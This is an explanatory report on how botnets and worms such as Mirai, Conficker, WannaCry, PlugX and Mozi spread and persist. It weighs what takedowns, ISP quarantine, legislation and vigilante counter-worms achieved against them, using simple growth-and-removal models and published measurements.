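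After a successful login, the bot sent the device's address and password to the operator's server. A separate program then logged in, identified the device's processor type, and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new bot deleted its own file, shut down competing malware, and scanned for other devices while it waited for commands. Mirai spread like a worm but depended on the operator's servers for each installation, so seizing those servers could stop new infections as well as attacks.

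The first scan came on August 1, 2016, from one address at an American hosting company, and lasted about two hours. The botnet appeared 40 minutes later. It had 834 devices scanning within a minute, 11,000 infected within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues report that it initially doubled in size every 75 minutes, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red and every nine for Blaster, two earlier Windows worms.

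The 75-minute doubling time matches the average for growth from one device to 64,500 in 20 hours, which takes about 16 doublings, but the growth was very uneven. In the first ten minutes, 11,000 devices joined, probably because the two-hour scan had already found many of them. Over the rest of the 20 hours, the botnet grew about sixfold, doubling roughly every eight hours.

Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 bots for much of September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. These are counts of addresses scanning at the start of each hour, which largely avoids the overcounting that affected many other botnet estimates.

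### The attacks of 2016

On September 21, 2016, Mirai hit the website Krebs on Security with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about twice the size of the largest earlier attack on a publicly named target. It also attacked OVH, a French hosting company.

A month later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that ran domain name service for many popular websites. The attack made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other sites hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services, which would make much of the disruption accidental. Their evidence is that the Dyn addresses under attack served Sony's PlayStation network and that the same botnet attacked other game companies that day.

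The researchers recorded 15,194 attacks in five months. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, which was attacked 616 times. Many of the attacks were on game servers, which suggests that some operators were selling attacks to players with grudges or to rival server owners.

### Publishing the code

On September 30, nine days after the attack on Krebs on Security, one of Mirai's authors, Paras Jha, posted the source code on a hacking forum. In December 2017 Jha and two other young Americans, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in federal court in Alaska. They had been helping the FBI with other cybercrime investigations, and in September 2018 a judge sentenced them to probation and community service instead of prison and required them to keep working with the FBI.

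Their cooperation could not undo the release of the code. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, though they could not prove that each had a different operator. The original botnet had lost its lead by mid-October. Three weeks after the release, a different botnet attacked Dyn, causing one of the most disruptive attacks of the year. Its software showed no sign of further development, so the attacker probably used little more than the published code.

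Other operators improved the leaked code. Between November and February the researchers saw 48 new lists of usernames and passwords. In late November one variant began using a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. This produced the peak of 600,000 bots and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in Germany. Police arrested a suspect in February 2017.

Emotet's return depended on a small group that still had its source code. Mirai's code was public, so after any one group was arrested, others could still use it to infect hundreds of thousands of vulnerable devices.

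### Why a restart is not enough

Like the KV malware, Mirai normally runs only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* by infecting seven devices with factory passwords and then restarting them. Mirai was no longer running on any of the devices after the restart.

They then reconnected the devices to the internet, repeating the test three times for each one. Six of the seven caught Mirai again in less than an hour on average, and the router lasted less than two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test. It refused all logins for half an hour after a failed attempt, so Mirai rarely had a chance to try the right password.

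A fairly small botnet can reinfect devices quickly. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, found in 2016 that Mirai probed the average internet address about once every ten minutes. One bot could check about 200 addresses a second, so 30,000 bots would have been enough to probe at that rate. The center considered this a low estimate because many bots were too slow to check that many addresses. Even so, a takedown that removed most of a 300,000-bot network could leave enough bots to find a newly restarted device within hours.

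### A model of growth and removal

A simple model from the study of infectious diseases shows what cleaning can and cannot achieve. Suppose that a fixed number of devices are vulnerable, and that a cleaned device becomes vulnerable again immediately. The model needs two rates:

- The spread rate, *b*, is the number of devices each bot would infect per hour if all the vulnerable devices were still uninfected.
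- The removal rate, *r*, is the share of bots that restarts and clean-ups remove per hour.

As the botnet grows, more of its probes reach devices that are already infected. If *s* is the share of vulnerable devices that are uninfected, each bot infects *b* × *s* new devices per hour. The botnet stops growing when *b* × *s* falls to *r*, which happens when the infected share of vulnerable devices reaches 1 − *r*/*b*. If *b* is four times *r*, for example, the botnet levels off at 75 percent of vulnerable devices.

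A one-time clean-up changes neither rate. Suppose a takedown removes 99 percent of the bots but fixes no vulnerabilities. The botnet must grow a hundredfold to regain its original size, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. That would take about 8.3 hours at Mirai's early doubling time of 75 minutes, or a little over two days at the slower pace of the rest of its first day.

This calculation slightly overstates the speed of recovery because growth slows as the botnet runs out of uninfected devices. With that slowdown included, the botnet would return to about half its old size after 6.6 doubling times and to 90 percent after nearly ten. Removing 99.9 percent of the bots instead of 99 percent would delay recovery by only another four hours at the faster rate.

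The calculation also assumes that someone can still install new copies. If police seized the servers that install them for a Mirai botnet, its remaining bots could not rebuild it on their own. But another operator with the same code could infect the same devices, which is why the 33 groups of servers mattered.

Continuous cleaning can shrink a botnet only if it is fast compared with the spread. Among customers whom Çetin and colleagues did not notify, the median infection lasted 66 hours, or a removal rate of about 1 percent per hour. If Mirai doubles every 75 minutes despite these removals, each bot must infect about 0.57 devices per hour. Mirai would then level off with 98 percent of vulnerable devices infected. Cutting the median infection to 26 hours would only reduce that to 95 percent.

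The real share was probably much lower, closer to half. SecurityWeek reported the security company Flashpoint's estimate that more than half a million devices were vulnerable in autumn 2016, when Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 bots. Mirai probably spread more slowly than the 75-minute figure implies. The 66-hour figure makes removal look slower than it was, because the researchers could not distinguish one long infection from several short ones separated by restarts.

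Fixing devices permanently is more effective because the bots then waste probes on devices they can't infect. If a share *v* of the originally vulnerable devices remains vulnerable, the botnet settles at *v* − *r*/*b* times the number of originally vulnerable devices, and it dies out if *v* is below *r*/*b*. To end the botnet, defenders have to fix more than half of the devices if *r*/*b* is one half, and more than 98 percent if it is 2 percent.

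### Quarantining infected customers

Internet providers are well placed to find these devices' owners. Çetin and colleagues found that 87 percent of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to home broadband networks. From November 2017 to April 2018, they worked with a European provider to test the effects of telling customers about an infection.

Researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers of an internet provider to three groups. The provider sent the first group an email. It quarantined the second group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites, such as online banks and antivirus services. When they tried to visit any other site, they saw a warning with instructions, which the provider also emailed to them. The third group heard nothing for 14 days.

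| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email made no measurable difference, and only about half of the recipients the researchers later interviewed remembered getting it. Quarantine worked better, but the groups were too small to show exactly how much better. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if they saw no sign of Mirai for another three weeks.

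Customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form, whether or not they had fixed anything. About a third told the provider they had run antivirus software on their computer, which does not help an infected camera. About 40 percent had taken the effective step of disconnecting a device.

Most customers stayed clean for much longer than the laboratory test would suggest. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only five were reinfected within five months. Some may have left the device unplugged or reset a router that had exposed it to the internet. That can't fully explain the low reinfection rate, because most customers who received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Some of these unwarned customers had very brief infections, perhaps because they used the device only occasionally or moved it to another network. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

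The result is still encouraging because it suggests that many household devices, unlike the laboratory devices, are not permanently exposed. The model's assumption that every cleaned device is immediately vulnerable again is therefore too strict for homes.

In a related paper, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin and coauthors studied 1,688 customers whose servers criminals could use to amplify attacks. Of the quarantined customers, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those who received only an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. Email may have helped more here because these customers could identify the server involved.

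Quarantine is expensive for the provider, while most of the benefit goes to the websites that the bots would have attacked. In the Mirai study, around half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. Nearly a fifth of the earlier group complained that they couldn't work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts.

### Finding and fixing vulnerable devices

Some companies can fix devices without involving their customers. Deutsche Telekom could update its routers remotely, and Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains the fall in infections after the November peak. Telefónica Colombia's network had more Mirai bots than any other, but the number fell by 98.5 percent between September 2016 and February 2017. It fell by 90 percent at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80 percent at Claro. The researchers suspected that these companies had taken action, but did not know how.

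Japan's NOTICE program, which began in February 2019, looks for weak passwords before criminals use them. A government research institute tries common passwords on devices across the country. When a password works, the institute tells the internet provider, which contacts the customer. The first results, published that June, covered about 90 million IP addresses. Between 31,000 and 42,000 of them offered a login prompt, and the institute got into 147 devices.

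The search found few devices for its size, though this also suggests that few Japanese devices were open to this kind of attack. A password scan cannot find devices with other flaws. It also relies on customers acting on the warning, and the European experiment gives little reason to expect them to act on an email.

Several governments have tried to stop companies from selling devices with shared passwords. Since 2020, California has required connected devices that allow logins from outside the home to have a unique password or make the owner choose a new one. Britain banned universal default passwords in April 2024 and made manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require products to be secure by default from December 2027. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes a 2017 US bill that covered only devices bought by the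 government. Congress passed a later version in 2020.

These laws mostly apply to new products, so they reduce the number of vulnerable devices only as people replace old ones. Censys, a company that scans the internet, still considers default passwords a widely exploited weakness almost ten years after Mirai. Unique passwords also don't fix software flaws such as the one in Deutsche Telekom's routers. Some people lost patience with owners and manufacturers and released programs such as Hajime and BrickerBot, which broke into vulnerable devices to block Mirai or disable the devices.

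### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024, was much more powerful than the original Mirai. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that it had infected between one and four million machines. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes an attack on October 31, 2025, that reached 29.7 terabits per second, almost 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs on Security. The bots included rented cloud servers and companies' firewalls, which can have much faster connections than household cameras.

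That October, Aisuru's bots helped start Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Mirai could not get past a router's block on incoming connections, but Kimwolf could reach devices on a home network, including digital photo frames, through residential proxy networks. These networks rent out household internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from those homes. In the model's terms, Kimwolf made many more devices vulnerable.

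The U.S. Department of Justice said that Kimwolf had infected more than a million devices, according to Security Affairs' *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet* (2026), while Krebs on Security reported two million. On January 2, 2026, the security company Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was using. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method and began competing for the same devices.

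In the March 2026 operation against Kimwolf, U.S. authorities also seized domain names and servers used by Aisuru and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice said Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000 and Kimwolf more than 25,000. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States (Krebs on Security).

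Very large attacks became more common in the months after the seizures. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from such attacks, blocked 805 attacks of more than one terabit per second between April and June, up from 130 in the first quarter. The number fell to 251 between July and September. In its report on those months, Cloudflare says the decline may reflect the action against the four botnets.

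The delay makes this explanation doubtful. Seizing the command servers should have had its greatest effect in the spring, and even the lower figure was nearly twice that of the first quarter. But these counts are an imperfect measure of the takedown because they include attacks from other botnets and attacks that bounce traffic off ordinary servers, a method that became more common in the first half of the year. There could have been even more attacks in the spring without the takedown.

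The evidence that the underlying problem remained is clearer. Cloudflare saw new variants, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. In August it blocked 57 petabytes of traffic it classified as Mirai's, about a fifth of all the attack traffic it blocked at that level of the network in the whole quarter. One Mirai attack that month lasted more than two days.

### Devices that arrive infected

Many of the devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet already contained malware when people bought them, so its operators did not need to guess their passwords. Google says the botnet included more than 10 million devices running versions of Android without Google's security protections. The operators used them mainly for advertising fraud. Google updated Android's built-in malware protection to block apps linked to BADBOX and sued the people behind the botnet in 2025. The FBI also warned the public about the botnet.

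Restarting a device doesn't remove malware that is part of the software it came with. New sales add bots even if the malware never spreads between devices. For example, if stores sold 10,000 infected boxes a month and people used each one for three years, about 360,000 would be in use at any time. Cutting off the servers would stop the operators from using those boxes, but the number in people's homes would fall only when sales stopped and owners threw them away.

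In November 2026, Google and other companies took down the servers of XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google concluded the Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself and sold criminals access to the boxes. Google stopped doing business with Videostrong. Experts involved in the takedown expected it to cut the botnet's access to another 10 million compromised devices, including karaoke machines.

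Google has also acted against the proxy networks that let attackers reach household devices. It disrupted IPIDEA in January 2026 and, with the FBI, NetNut in July. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links NetNut to infections with Mirai variants. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its malware and gave technical details to other companies and the police. Closing such a network can protect many devices from botnets like Kimwolf without anyone updating them, but only until criminals find another way to reach them.

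## Worms that keep spreading without an operator

Most of the botnets described so far had operators who fought to keep them or rebuilt them, but some worms have kept spreading for years after their makers lost control or gave up.

### Conficker after 2009

By March 2009, the campaign to block Conficker's domain names had cut the worm's author off from versions A and B, but the worm kept spreading without commands to computers that lacked Microsoft's patch. Version B also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, which made it harder to remove. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the blocking began.

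Xakep (2009) reported more than 6.5 million computers infected with the worm in December 2009. The Rendon Group's study reported more than five million in early 2011. Asghari and his coauthors put the number at nearly a million by about the end of 2014. DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

The security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million Conficker infections during 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. This is higher than the earlier figure, but it probably doesn't mean that Conficker was growing again, because a yearly total isn't comparable with the number of computers infected at one moment. Even in six weeks at the end of 2014, Conficker's sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses, although only about a million computers had the worm.

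### How fast it declined

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. They divided hourly address counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and discarded sudden drops, most of which occurred because the sinkhole was offline.

In every country the number of bots grew, leveled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the decline with the formula *H* × *e*^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ)), where *H* is the number of bots at the peak, *t* − *t*ₚ is the number of weeks since the peak, and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median rate was 0.009, which is a decline of about 37 percent a year. The number of bots fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest.

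At the median rate, the number of Conficker infections halves in about a year and a half, but it takes nearly ten years to fall by 99 percent. The rate already takes new infections into account, so people were cleaning or replacing infected computers faster than the number fell. Arrests don't explain the decline, because it had begun before police caught members of a fake-antivirus ring linked to the worm in mid-2011.

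### Did national clean-up campaigns help?

Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries set up national centers to help clean infected computers. These centers typically collected data from sinkholes, told internet providers which customers were infected, and offered those customers advice and removal tools.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections declined faster in countries that had the centers. A statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time. With so few centers to compare, though, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

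The centers may also have made little effort to remove this worm. Organizers in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had an operator. Staff at the German center said much of the country's response came before the center opened in 2010.

Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Both providers had relatively low infection peaks, so their work may still have helped.

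Ignoring Conficker was probably a mistake, because computers that still had it were often vulnerable to newer malware. About 15 percent of the IP addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole over six weeks also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Matching the addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6 percent, which is still high for two programs that each infected only a small share of broadband customers.

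Software piracy and technological development explained 78 percent of the variation in how badly countries were affected at the peak, after the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing access to their software.

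### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, which combined a worm with ransomware, began spreading on May 12, 2017. It used EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing that hackers had allegedly stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency and then published. Although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including some in Britain's National Health Service, and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim.

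Before spreading or encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name. If it got an answer, it stopped. Nobody owned the name until two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered it on the day of the outbreak and ended the attack without expecting to. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, thinks the worm's creators probably added the check to avoid researchers' test machines. Some of these machines answer requests for any domain name to imitate a working internet connection.

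Registering the kill-switch domain didn't remove any copies of the worm or fix any computers. Hankins said the kill switch had prevented about 60 million ransomware activations in June 2019 alone, so someone still had to keep the domain online two years after the outbreak.

Other versions of WannaCry kept spreading because they ignored the kill switch. In the last three months of 2018, the security company Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers. It found 12,481 different files in these attempts, but saw the original WannaCry only 40 times. Mackenzie examined 2,725 of the files, which accounted for nearly 98 percent of the attempts, and every one bypassed the kill switch. In about half, someone had deleted or altered the domain name it checked. In the rest, the program continued whatever the result. Whoever made these changes seems to have edited the finished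 program without the source code, so they probably weren't WannaCry's creators.

The ransomware in all 2,725 files was also broken. Its compressed archive would not unpack properly, so the samples that Mackenzie ran encrypted nothing and displayed no ransom note. This probably helped these versions last, since the owner of an infected computer had little reason to notice a problem. The most common version appeared two days after the original outbreak. It also protected computers from the working ransomware, because WannaCry skips machines that already have a copy.

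### Old infections in industrial networks

A kill switch that depends on the internet doesn't work in a network without internet access. Carhart and Hoff, who investigate incidents for the industrial security company Dragos, report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026) that WannaCry and Conficker are still spreading in industrial networks. They say it is not unusual to find between 10 and 70 different old infections at one site. They mostly see organizations that have asked for help, so their experience isn't a measure of how common the problem is.

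Old industrial control systems are hard to patch or replace. A system from 2003 may still run Windows XP because replacing it would require the manufacturer's approval, a long shutdown and possibly millions of dollars. Even an approved patch may have to wait for a shutdown that happens only once or twice a year. Current antivirus programs often don't run on these systems. After a clean-up, contractors can bring a worm back on a laptop or USB stick.

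Leaving the worms alone can also do harm. WannaCry's constant search for new victims can overload old network equipment and interfere with the machines that control a factory. But a badly planned clean-up can be worse than the infection. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart writes that some such clean-ups have almost put companies out of business.

If Conficker had continued to decline at the median rate, its roughly one million infections in late 2014 would have fallen to about 3,000 by the end of 2026. The real number is probably higher because sinkholes can't detect computers in isolated networks, and the computers that stay infected longest are often hard to patch or replace. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever."

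### The PlugX worm

PlugX is a program that Chinese state hackers have used since at least 2008 to control other people's computers. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda released a version that spreads on USB sticks, probably to steal files from computers with no internet connection. On an infected stick, PlugX hides the owner's files and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut opens the files, so nothing seems wrong, but it also installs PlugX on the computer. SecurityWeek reports that PlugX then checks every 30 seconds for another stick to infect.

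Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* described outbreaks in five countries, including Papua New Guinea and Ghana. Copies of the worm contacted a server at a fixed IP address, which the worm's operators later abandoned. The French security company Sekoia thought they probably did so because the worm had infected too many computers to manage.

In September 2023 Sekoia took over the IP address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses then contacted it every day, although Sekoia's researchers had expected only a few thousand victims. Over six months, it received connections from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries.

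PlugX sends no identifier for each machine, so nobody knows how many computers these addresses represent. SecurityWeek also reports an estimate of 20,000 new infections a day. If that many more computers were being infected, the daily total should have risen quickly unless almost as many were disappearing. More likely, many of the "new" infections were computers already infected whose addresses had changed.

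### Two ways to remove PlugX

PlugX did not check who sent its commands, so Sekoia could remove it remotely. The simpler method was to send the malware's own self-delete command. One reply from the server could clean a computer, but any infected USB stick stayed infected and could bring the worm back.

The second method sent a small program that removed the worm from the computer and any infected USB stick plugged into it, and moved the owner's files back to their normal place. Aimé and Meslay considered this very intrusive because it changed folders and deleted data on people's sticks. Neither method could reach offline computers or USB sticks that weren't plugged in, and the researchers called the worm "nearly unstoppable."

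Sekoia worried about the legal risks of changing other people's computers, so it left the decision to each country's authorities. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, the authorities would list the networks they wanted to clean and get access to the removal system for three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections and 22 were interested in removal, but only ten went ahead. Most of the cleaning used the self-delete command.

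French authorities began the operation on July 18, 2024. By late December the server had sent 59,475 removal commands or programs to 5,539 addresses, according to The Hacker News (2024). That is almost 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because infected USB sticks kept reinfecting computers. Sekoia said the number of addresses was small because the most infected countries had not taken part and some participants had included only certain networks.

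The FBI used the French technique in the United States with a court's permission. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had removed PlugX from more than 4,200 American computers. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) gives the figure as 4,258 computers and networks, compared with at least 45,000 American addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. As with Emotet, the share of machines cleaned was probably higher than these figures imply.

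### A worm that has not declined

Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. Every infected device can supply the malware to the next one, so Mozi can spread without the central servers that Mirai needed. In late 2023 someone sent the bots a program that shut down the malware and replaced it. Researchers suspect that either Mozi's authors or the Chinese authorities sent it.

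*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, with no clear decline. Other researchers had found about 17,000 a day in 2022. If these counts are comparable, the shutdown program had little lasting effect.

Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was two days. Mozi must therefore have been infecting several thousand devices a day to stay the same size, as in the model where new infections balance removals. Some of these devices may have been new to the internet. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect someone had connected a batch of outdated devices.

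### What usually ends the infections

Direct removal accounts for little of the decline in these cases. The French-led and American operations together reported cleaning fewer than 10,000 PlugX addresses and computers, while about ten times as many addresses had been contacting Sekoia's server each day. Conficker lost most of its infections, but national clean-up centers had no measurable effect on that decline.

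Conficker most likely declined because people replaced their computers or moved to newer versions of Windows. Patches also prevented new infections, and Microsoft's updates included a tool that removed common malware. The evidence for replacement is indirect. Infections fell only slightly faster in countries that were quicker to give up Windows XP and Vista (correlation 0.26). In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those versions of Windows did, which suggests that people with infected computers tended to replace them later than everyone else.

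Replacing and patching computers worked against Conficker partly because the worm could not adapt. Without an author to update it, it kept using the same flaw and the same ways of spreading while the number of vulnerable computers fell. Mozi couldn't adapt either. The newest flaw it used dated from 2022, and the researchers saw no new versions during their study, but it survived because enough old devices remained vulnerable. WannaCry changed, but only because people edited it.

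## Counter-worms and vigilante disinfection

Conficker lingered for years because people were slow to patch or replace their computers. A counter-worm is a self-spreading program meant to speed up the cleanup by removing another worm or closing the vulnerability it exploits. It can reach machines whose owners ignore warnings, but only by breaking into them.

### From Reaper to Code Green

The idea of a counter-worm is almost as old as the worm. In 1971 Bob Thomas of the American research company BBN wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved from one mainframe computer to another. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself, and another program, Reaper, that found and deleted Creeper.

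Viruses, which copy themselves into other programs or disks, later spread among personal computers, and some removed other viruses. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (Bontchev, 1994) gives the example of Den_Zuko, which deleted a virus called Brain and took its place. Other people wrote viruses meant only to fight other viruses, but users considered these just as unwelcome.

In 2001 a worm called Code Red spread among Windows web servers, and someone wrote Code Green to patch the servers it attacked. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) describes several proposals of this kind. Code Green probably never spread. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, list it only as a program that somebody wrote, whereas Welchia's author released that worm.

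### Welchia

The Blaster worm began spreading on August 11, 2003, through a flaw in a Windows service that lets programs on different computers work together. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed within weeks and got in through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, then downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch. Microsoft said the patching did not always work.

Welchia caused more trouble on some networks than Blaster did. Blaster scanned for new victims fairly slowly, while Welchia first sent out a flood of pings to find addresses in use. Weaver and Ellis blame a fault in this scanning code for disrupting the internal network of the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions* also describes severe congestion at Microsoft's website, where copies of Welchia downloaded the patch.

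Each copy of Welchia checked the computer's date and shut itself down if the year was 2004. This was a sensible precaution, since the patches it had installed would keep working without it. But the shutdown didn't prevent the faulty scanning in the months before 2004.

Welchia's author may not have meant well, because the worm also opened a back door on every computer it infected. Weaver and Ellis think the author installed the patch to keep other intruders out and removed Blaster because it made computers unstable, and a criminal who wanted to keep control of the computers would have had the same reasons.

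### Three programs on household devices

Vigilantes also began targeting poorly secured cameras and home routers. Three programs were meant to protect these devices from criminals, or at least to keep criminals from using them.

| Program | What it did to a device | Estimated reach | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux.Wifatch | Removed other malware and closed Telnet | Tens of thousands of devices | Protection ended until Wifatch returned |
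| Hajime | Blocked four common routes for attacks | About 40,000 devices at a time, with a peak of 95,746 | Protection ended at first, but many devices could restart Hajime from March 2018 |
| BrickerBot | Tried to secure it, or erased its storage | 10 million devices, according to its author | An erased device stayed broken |

**Linux.Wifatch.** An independent researcher found Wifatch on his home router in 2014. Symantec (2015) thought it mostly got in by trying weak passwords over Telnet, as Mirai later did. Wifatch then shut Telnet down and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device. It also removed several well-known kinds of malware. It could set one make of video recorder to restart every week, perhaps because it had no better way to keep malware off.

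The infected devices formed a peer-to-peer network that distributed updates. Symantec watched the network for months without seeing it used in an attack, but found back doors through which the authors could have made the devices do almost anything. The back doors accepted only signed commands.

*Benevolent malware?* (Wanner, 2016) describes an infected device found more than two years after the first sighting of Wifatch. According to the device's message, a restart would remove Wifatch, but Wifatch "or more harmful software" would then infect the device again.

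Radware's *Hajime IoT Botnet* reports that two researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016. It infected many of the same devices as Mirai, then blocked four ports, the numbered channels through which outsiders reach a device's services. Internet providers use one of these ports to manage customers' routers, so blocking it could also have interfered with legitimate repairs.

Hajime used BitTorrent's public network to find updates, which gave researchers an unusual chance to count its bots. Each bot had its own cryptographic key, so Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, could count keys instead of relying on internet addresses. They found about 40,000 bots online at a time in early 2018. The number roughly doubled in late March after Hajime's operator added an attack on MikroTik routers. In May the operator added another attack,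 using flaws made public ten days earlier, and the botnet peaked 31 hours later.

The more than 10.5 million keys that the researchers saw in four months can't be read as a count of the devices Hajime protected, because a device got a new key when it restarted and caught Hajime again, and after certain updates. The median key lasted only about five hours. On March 26, 2018, the operator made Hajime able to survive a restart on one type of processor, which about three-quarters of the bots used. By a later ten-day period, the median had risen only from 5.6 to 6.9 hours, so most of the turnover remained.

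Nobody established what Hajime was for. By the end of the study it had launched no attacks, and some people suspected a well-meaning hacker was behind it. But its bots checked for signed updates every midnight, so the operator could have turned tens of thousands of them into attackers within about a day.

BrickerBot's creator, who used the names Janit0r and the Doctor, wanted to destroy vulnerable devices before criminals could recruit them. F5's *BrickerBot* dates the project to November 2016, shortly after Mirai's largest attacks. The program broke into a device and overwrote its storage with random data, according to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*. The owner then had to reinstall the device's software or replace the device.

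Radware found that BrickerBot ran on a limited number of devices and attacked others from there without copying itself to them, so it was not a worm. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) reports that one of the company's decoy devices recorded 1,895 attack attempts in four days.

BrickerBot's developer said that destroying devices was "Plan B." In Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, he describes 84 routines that tried to secure devices first, and says that some devices were too badly designed to save. His work cut off service for customers of several internet providers. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that he listed these outages himself in a farewell message left on hundreds of hacked routers. He also published his code, which contained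 at least one attack unknown to manufacturers, so criminals could now use that attack too.

BrickerBot's author is the only source for the figure of ten million devices, which is many times Flashpoint's 2016 estimate of the number of devices vulnerable to Mirai. Both figures could be right, because BrickerBot had more ways of breaking in than Mirai, but there is little reason to take his at face value.

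It is also hard to say how much these programs weakened Mirai. Hajime and BrickerBot were reportedly active while Mirai shrank in the winter of 2016–17, but internet providers were fixing routers during the same months.

### What happens when two worms race

A counter-worm written by hand may arrive too late, because some worms, such as Slammer, spread too fast for people to respond. Castañeda, Sezer and Xu (2004), in *WORM vs. WORM*, proposed a way to turn a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that removes the original from infected machines. The anti-worm would keep part of the original's method of attack so that it could reach the same machines. They tried the idea on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer.

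Weaver and Ellis simulated such a race among 300,000 vulnerable computers. Both worms checked 200 addresses a second, and neither could take a computer from the other. When the counter-worm started after the malicious worm had infected 0.01 percent of the computers, it protected less than 3 percent of the total in the median run. Starting any later made it practically useless. Even if both worms started together, the counter-worm would save only half of the computers on average.

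This is because two equally fast worms grow by the same factor until they run out of computers to infect. At 0.01 percent, the malicious worm has 30 copies and the counter-worm has one. The ratio stays close to 30 to 1, so the counter-worm ends up with about one computer in 31.

The race goes better if the counter-worm can also clean infected computers, as Welchia did. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy modeled this case. Let *s* be the share of computers that are still vulnerable, *a* the share with the malicious worm and *b* the share with the counter-worm. If nobody removes either worm by hand, their equations come down to:

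- d*a*/d*t* = *β*ₐ*sa* − *β*ᵦ*ab*
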